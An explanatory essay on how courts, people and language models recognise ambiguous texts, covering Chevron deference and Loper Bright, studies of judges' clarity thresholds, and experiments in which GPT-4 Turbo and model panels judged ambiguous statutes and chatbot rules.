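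These conversations and math problems are underspecified because they lack facts. Ambiguity may be represented differently inside a model. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models on recipes and children's stories in which they had replaced pairs of words with single made-up words. "Structalade" stood for both "structure" and "marmalade", and "papango" for both "mango" and "papaya". Inside the models, an ambiguous word like "structalade" took on one of its meanings in context, while a general word like "papango" stayed general. If larger models do the same, a probe might find a missing fact more easily than a second meaning, because the model may already represent only the first meaning.

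### All, some or none of the readings

None of these methods lists every reading of a text, and flagging an unclear case doesn't require such a list. But most depend on some of the readings. Comparing answers works only if the model reaches two readings that lead to different answers, and Kim and colleagues' method needs one reading and enough knowledge to make that reading informative.

Probes come closest to detecting ambiguity without working out the possible readings, since they work before the model has written anything. But researchers could train them only because someone had already decided which questions were unclear, either by working out the readings or by deliberately removing a fact.

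It is also unclear whether a probe of this kind would help in the park case. The sentence "An ambulance wants to enter the park" is no vaguer than "A truck wants to enter the park", and the rule is the same in both cases. The ambulance is harder because of the rule's purpose, so a probe that detects missing details would have little to detect. It might succeed if the model's activations represented both the reading that keeps the ambulance out and the one that lets it in, but then the model would have worked out the possible readings.

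A detector's flag is much stronger evidence that a rule is ambiguous than the absence of a flag is that the rule is clear, because a model that always uses the same reading gives consistent answers whether or not another reasonable reading exists.

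## Courts and language models judging whether a text is clear

For forty years, US federal judges had to do something close to the gatekeeper's job. When someone challenged a government agency's reading of a statute, the judges first asked whether the statute was ambiguous. If it was, they had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Chevron* (1984) and ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges applied it in thousands of cases, and whether they found the statute ambiguous often decided who won.

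### Chevron's two steps

*Chevron* was about what the Clean Air Act meant by a "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the polluting equipment in the same industrial grouping as one source, as if it sat under a single bubble.

At step one, a judge used the usual tools of interpretation to find out whether Congress had settled the question. If it had, an agency that read the statute differently lost. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible. In *Chevron*, the Court found that Congress had not settled the question and upheld the agency's bubble rule.

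At step one, judges had to recognize whether the text was clear, and it was mostly the agency that resolved unclear texts. But judges had more help than a gatekeeper does, because the agency had proposed one reading and its opponents had usually proposed another, so the judges could start by comparing them.

In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) studied how federal appeals courts used the two steps. They found 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes in published decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. Judges applied the two steps to 1,166 of them.

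| Where the analysis ended | Interpretations | Agency won | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step one (statute clear) | 349 | 136 (39.0%) | 213 (61.0%) |
| Step two (statute unclear) | 817 | 766 (93.8%) | 51 (6.2%) |

Seventy percent of these interpretations reached step two. Easy questions rarely reach court, so this figure is a poor guide to how clear statutes usually are.

Nobody can count misses and false alarms here, because there is no answer key showing which statutes were really ambiguous. In the 213 cases that government agencies lost at step one, judges held that the statute clearly ruled out the agency's reading. If some of those agencies were competent interpreters acting in good faith, the judges failed to recognize some ambiguous statutes. But agencies also have reasons to stretch a statute, and some of the 213 readings were probably indefensible.

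Judges could also skip the question of ambiguity. A court would uphold a reasonable agency reading whether the statute was ambiguous or clearly supported it, so a judge who found the reading reasonable could stop there. Barnett and Walker cite an earlier count in which judges did this for 72 of 253 interpretations. In their own data, they classed similar decisions as reaching step two, so some of the 817 probably contain no explicit finding of ambiguity.

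Judges who took the shortcut approved the agency's reading without saying whether the statute was clear. That question could matter later, because an agency could replace a court's reading of a statute with its own unless the court had called the statute unambiguous.

The rate at which courts found ambiguity also varied. In a study by Thomas Merrill that Barnett and Walker cite, 44% of the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decisions from 1984 to 1990 reached step two. In a more recent three-year count of appeals court decisions, 59% ended in deference at step two, according to *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step*. The Supreme Court thus found ambiguity less often than the appeals courts, even though it tends to take disputes that have divided other judges. Its justices may have been slower to call a text ambiguous, though the studies cover different years and different mixes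 of cases.

### How clear a text has to be

Two judges can read a statute the same way and still disagree about whether it is ambiguous. Suppose both think there is a 75% chance that a statute forbids what an agency did. The first judge considers a statute clear at 65% confidence and therefore rules against the agency. The second requires 90% and therefore calls the statute ambiguous and upholds the agency's reading if it is reasonable.

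In a 2016 book review, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that "no definitive guide exists" for telling clear statutes from ambiguous ones. Doerfler's *How Clear is “Clear”?* (2023) quotes this along with a blunter remark from another judge, Frank Easterbrook: "There is no metric for clarity." Scher's *Beyond Words* (2025) reports that Kavanaugh also thought judges set different thresholds for clarity in practice.

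Judges can differ enormously in how often they find a text ambiguous. In *Loper Bright*, the Court wrote that one judge "might see ambiguity everywhere" while another "might never encounter it". It cited articles by two appeals court judges, Laurence Silberman and Raymond Kethledge, who was writing after almost ten years on the bench. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance. If 70% of interpretations reach step two, a judge who hears ten of them has about a 1 in 170,000 chance of getting only clear ones.

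A town could fix part of this problem by giving all its gatekeepers the same threshold. They would still disagree whenever one thought a reading was 95% likely to be right and another thought it was 60% likely.

### The end of Chevron

The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* mainly because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Disagreement about ambiguity was a supporting reason. The Court called the *Chevron* test unworkable because the concept of ambiguity "has always evaded meaningful definition". Justice Antonin Scalia had asked "How clear is clear?" in 1989, and the Court thought judges were no closer to an answer.

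The majority held that judges can find the best reading of any statute if they use every tool they have, but that they have no dependable way to tell whether a statute is ambiguous. This is nearly the reverse of the idea that a hard case is easier to recognize than to decide. On this view, a judge should look for the best reading without first asking whether the statute is ambiguous.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a court should defer if it finishes interpreting a statute and finds that Congress left an ambiguity or a gap. The majority called this no guide at all. It argued that a judge who keeps working will reach the best reading, so the dissent must want judges to give up before then, and they have no way to know when. The dissent pointed out that other interpretive tools also apply to ambiguous texts. One is the rule of lenity, so judges still have to recognize ambiguity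 in criminal cases.

Kagan's dissent also predicted that judges who argue about which statutes are ambiguous would then argue about how much "respect" to give an agency's view, which *Loper Bright* still allows them to consider. This is a good reply, because judges who can't agree on whether a statute is ambiguous may agree no more often on its best reading, and the justices in *Loper Bright* disagreed about how to read the Administrative Procedure Act.

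### Hard to know, or impossible to know

*The “Ambiguity” Fallacy* (Doerfler, 2020) also distinguishes two senses in which judges use the word "ambiguous". In the weak sense, a statute is ambiguous if its meaning is difficult to know. In the strong sense, it is ambiguous if its meaning is still unknowable after a judge has considered all the evidence. If a gatekeeper is unsure whether to admit an ambulance and then finds a state law admitting emergency vehicles to every park, the rule was ambiguous only in the weak sense.

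Doerfler argues that *Chevron* required the strong kind, because judges had to use all the traditional tools of interpretation before they deferred. They recognized an ambiguous statute by trying and failing to work out what it meant. The main reason to expect recognition to be easier is that it can stop earlier, but judges weren't supposed to stop early at step one of *Chevron*. So their trouble with step one is weak evidence about a gatekeeper who only has to notice two defensible readings and call someone.

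Other legal rules do depend on an early judgment about whether a text is clear. Under some of them, a judge starts with a statute's text and consults the record of debates in Congress only if the text is unclear. Doerfler's 2023 article calls these *evidence rules* because they control which evidence a judge considers while searching for the meaning. *Decision rules*, such as lenity and *Chevron*, govern what the judge does when that search has failed.

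An escalation system that flags whatever looks unclear at first will send people many cases that a little research would have settled. One that does the research first will flag fewer cases, but it will spend much more effort on each case and will need a way to determine when further research is pointless.

### Clear enough for what?

Doerfler doesn't think the lack of a single standard is a problem. On this account, calling a text clear means calling it clear enough for present purposes, and those purposes differ from one legal rule to another. Judges who disagree about how clear a text must be are very often disagreeing about what the legal rule is for.

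A simple formula captures the idea for the park gate. Suppose a gatekeeper has confidence c in an outcome, a wrong decision does harm L, and asking a supervisor, who always gets the answer right, costs E. Deciding alone is then worthwhile if (1 − c)L is less than E, which means

c > 1 − E/L.

If asking costs $5 and wrongly turning away a delivery truck costs $50, the gatekeeper should decide without asking when more than 90% sure. If wrongly turning away an ambulance costs $50,000, the threshold is 99.99%.

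This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but how bad a mistake would be doesn't affect whether all reasonable readings agree about the truck. A gatekeeper who follows the formula will sometimes escalate a clear case because the stakes are high, or decide a hard one because they are low. The formula also needs an accurate value for c, and people are often confident about cases that divide others.

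### Reasons to find ambiguity or deny it

Judges applying *Chevron* knew that finding a statute ambiguous would favor the agency. Agencies won 94% of the time at step two, which courts reached only if they found the statute ambiguous, and 39% of the time when courts found it clear at step one. Judges therefore had a motive to find a statute ambiguous if they wanted the agency to win and clear if they wanted it to lose.

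The figures don't prove that judges acted on these motives. An agency that has plainly misread a statute should lose at step one, so a difference would exist even if every judge were impartial. Barnett and Walker also found that judges chose to apply the two-step framework about equally often to conservative and liberal agency interpretations (74% and 75%). But judges made that choice before step one, and *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, by Barnett, Boyd and Walker, cites several scholars who found that politics influenced how appeals courts reviewed agencies' interpretations. Policy preferences also influenced how the law students tested by Farnsworth and colleagues judged ambiguity, even though the students had nothing at stake.

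Outside *Chevron* cases, judges often have reason to deny ambiguity. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, notes that a finding of ambiguity can oblige a court to favor a criminal defendant or admit outside evidence about a contract. Such a finding also makes it harder for the court to present its decision as the only one the words allowed. In *Ambiguity in Law*, Garner describes courts calling a losing argument plausible or substantial but stopping just short of calling it reasonable.

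Garner also describes a familiar sequence of appeals in which the trial court, the next court and the highest court each find a text unambiguous, but each gives it a different meaning. Their disagreement is good evidence that the text was ambiguous, though not proof, because judges can make mistakes. None of the three courts would have flagged the text as unclear.

In a 2023 article, Doerfler accepts that judges can exaggerate how clear a text is, but argues that any alternative has the same weakness. A judge who can pass off a likely reading as clear could, if asked for the best reading instead, pass off an unlikely one as more likely than not. This is a strong objection to the expectation that *Loper Bright* will make judges more impartial. It also means that the *Chevron* record reflects both how well judges can recognize an unclear text and how willing they are to admit it, and these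 are hard to separate.

### GPT-4 Turbo and eight appeals

A language model has no stake in who wins a lawsuit, so a judge might hope to use one as a second opinion. Scher tested this idea with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. The test used eight cases from 2023 to January 2025 in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had explicitly ruled on whether a text was ambiguous.

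Scher turned each dispute into a question that GPT-4 Turbo could answer with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", and used another model to write 100 versions of the question. For each version, Scher recorded the five numbers that GPT-4 Turbo was most likely to give and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. If GPT-4 Turbo gave 100 a probability of 0.6, 50 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.1, the average would be 75. Scher took an average near 0 or 100 to mean that the text was clear, and one near the middle to mean that it was ambiguous.

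| Case and question | The judges | Model's average | Scher's label for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero*: is queuing for a security check work time? | Ambiguous | 66 | Ambiguous |
| *M&T Farms*: is selling partners' crops a "farming activity"? | Ambiguous | 98 | Not ambiguous |
| *Trumbull*: does a pistol take a "large capacity magazine"? | Majority: ambiguous; concurrence: not | 100 | Not ambiguous |
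| *Gonzales*: does "function or duty" mean only duties an official can't delegate? | Majority: not ambiguous; concurrence and dissent: ambiguous | Almost 100 | Not ambiguous |
| *Paulson*: does a time limit in a tax law apply to both of two verbs? | Majority: not ambiguous; dissent: ambiguous | Near 100 | Not ambiguous |
| *Leuthauser*: are airport screeners law enforcement officers? | Not ambiguous | 32 | Ambiguous |
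| *Toledo*: does "charged with" include informal charges? | Not ambiguous | 43 | Ambiguous |
| *Scheu*: did a man who dragged a woman into a cornfield "abduct" her? | Not ambiguous | 99 | Not ambiguous |

The model's label differs from the majority's in four of the eight cases, which gives Scher's headline figure of 50%. Another passage of the article counts five matches because it overlooks *Trumbull*. It also mentions only one divided court, while the table lists three. The exact count hardly matters with so few cases, since four matches out of eight are statistically compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

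A program that called every text clear would have matched the majority in five of the eight cases. The model does even worse if a case counts as hard whenever at least one judge found the text ambiguous. Five cases were hard by that standard, and the model flagged only *Buero*. It also flagged two of the three cases in which no judge is recorded as finding ambiguity, so it classified only two of the eight correctly.

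However, Scher never asked the model whether a text was ambiguous. In *Buero*, the model's scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so it often gave a confident "yes" to one wording of the question and a confident "no" to another, even though the average of 66 looks like hesitation. Scher concludes that the model agreed with the court for the wrong reason.

People would probably not give the smooth spread of moderate answers that Scher contrasts with these clusters. Most of the people who judged whether Superfan had lied took a side, as did most of those who read Solan and colleagues' insurance stories.

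Some of the questions also differed from the ones the judges faced. In *Toledo*, the court looked at the rest of the extradition treaty and at similar treaties, while the model was given two words and a mention of a treaty. In *Trumbull*, the majority called "large capacity magazine" ambiguous because "large" is a matter of degree, but the concurring judge thought this made the phrase vague, not ambiguous. Scher asked the model only about a pistol loaded with 17 rounds, and the official definition was more than 15 rounds. The phrase may be unclear in general and still be easy to apply to that pistol. The judges in *Trumbull* agreed about the result even though they disagreed about whether the text was ambiguous.

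*Paulson* is the strongest evidence that the model missed a hard case. A tax law covers people who "receive", or have "on the date of the decedent's death", property from an estate. The majority held that the date applies only to having property, so someone who receives it years later can owe the tax. The model rated it almost certain that the date applies to both verbs. Scher counts this as a match because neither the majority nor the model classified the text as ambiguous. But they gave opposite readings, both with high confidence, and a dissenting judge thought the text was ambiguous.

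### When models agree and courts don't

In other tests that Scher describes, models were also confident about unclear texts. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman gave models a loan agreement that didn't mention early repayment, and repeatedly asked how sure they were that it allowed the borrower to repay early. The models answered that it clearly didn't, but the court in the real case had held that the agreement was ambiguous.

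In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. The court held that this counted as physically restraining the cashier, because he had no choice but to stay where he was. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but also asked three language models ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. All their definitions required bodily contact or a device. The answers varied so little that a program that tested clarity by measuring disagreement among them would have classified the phrase as clear, and would probably have concluded that the cashier was not physically restrained.

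Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to measure its uncertainty. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a model gives a less probable answer. At zero, the model always gives the most probable one, so a model that assigns 51% probability to one answer and 49% to the other would give the same answer every time. Scher, following the law professor Jonathan Choi, therefore used the probabilities themselves.

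Choi's own results suggest that comparing different models would flag a great many texts as unclear. Eight models that answered the same questions about ordinary meaning hardly agreed, scoring 0.05 on a measure of agreement, while the 1,007 people who answered those questions scored 0.29. Models may agree on one phrase and disagree on the next, and whether they agree doesn't closely match whether people do.

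### Five models and an AI constitution

He and colleagues tested disagreement between models on a larger scale, using their panel of five model judges and 56 rules for a chatbot. The judges disagreed about two of the rules in more than 85% of conversations. One required the chatbot to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other to show a desire only for humanity's benefit. Many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with either, so the judges had to decide whether a reply that ignored the subject broke the rule.

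They measured disagreement by the entropy of the panel's verdicts,

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of models that gave verdict y. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

He and colleagues then repeated the test for the five rules on which unguided models disagreed most, using 5,000 conversations with each of their 12 interpretive strategies. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Because the five rules were chosen for their high disagreement, there was more for guidance to reduce than there would have been with the other 51.

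A model also rewrote five disputed rules. This time a single model judged each conversation once with each of 12 strategies, and the table shows how much its judgments of the same conversation differed on average.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
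| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first rewrite shows why this can work. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, while a lenient reader could say it doesn't. Both would agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture. But the rewrite also weakens the rule, since a chatbot could now stay neutral when a user defends torture. Most people who checked these rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning.

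It is harder to explain why disagreement fell with the last two rewrites. "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" seems no clearer than "minimize long-term risks", and a recipe does neither. The drop may be due to how one model responds to particular words. If so, other readers could still find the rule unclear.

Models can agree on how to apply a rule that is still unclear. If a developer tells all five models to read a rule narrowly, they may agree on every conversation, even though a competent person could still defend the broad reading. The case becomes clear only if someone with authority over the rule has rejected the broad reading. Otherwise, the instruction has removed the disagreement that could have sent the case to a person.

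Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar criticism. They think disagreement shows that a rule leaves a moral choice to whoever applies it, and that He and colleagues mistakenly treat this disagreement as noise. If all five models had agreed about humanity's benefit, someone would still have had to make that choice, but nobody would have noticed.

### Picking one meaning without mentioning the others

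Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations, chooses one, and presents it as settled. They worry more about models than about people, who also do this, because so many users ask the same few systems and treat the answers as final. A court, by contrast, gives reasons for its interpretation and offers a chance to appeal.

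An Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages at least allude to such acts. A librarian would learn more from a short explanation of why the book is hard to classify than from a yes-or-no verdict.

Judge Newsom first experimented with ChatGPT in *Snell* (2024), a case about a landscaper who had put a trampoline into the ground in a customer's yard and whose insurance covered only "landscaping". One dictionary definition required landscaping to be natural and another required it to look attractive. Neither matched Newsom's own sense of the word, but ChatGPT's broader definition did. A model asked whether installing the trampoline is landscaping may answer flatly that it is, or that it isn't if the question is worded differently.

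The court decided *Snell* on other grounds, so ChatGPT's answer did not affect the outcome. But Scher worries that judges who face conflicting dictionaries will use a model to settle a word's meaning without considering whether the word is ambiguous. The incentives that Garner describes could make judges eager for a tool that offers one confident definition.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer examples and arguments but no measurements of their own. Some of the earlier experiments support them. GPT-4o identified far more of Shore and colleagues' ambiguous sentences when the prompt offered "Ambiguous" as an answer, so a model may often pick a meaning without saying so because it hasn't been asked to do anything else. But asking can also lead a model to flag clear text. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly every programming exercise as unclear, whether it was or not.

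Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest encouraging models to reveal ambiguity by rewarding them during training for listing alternative interpretations, and by designing chatbots to show several interpretations side by side. They also describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts conflict, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the policy's writers, who can clarify the wording.

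That system relies on the same instability that Scher counted against GPT-4 Turbo. Scher reworded the question, not the rule, so the eight appeals are only a rough test of the system. Among them, the system would have flagged *Buero*, but also *Leuthauser* and *Toledo*, which the court found clear. It would have missed *M&T Farms*, *Trumbull*, *Gonzales* and *Paulson*, because the model gave nearly the same confident answer however Scher worded the question.
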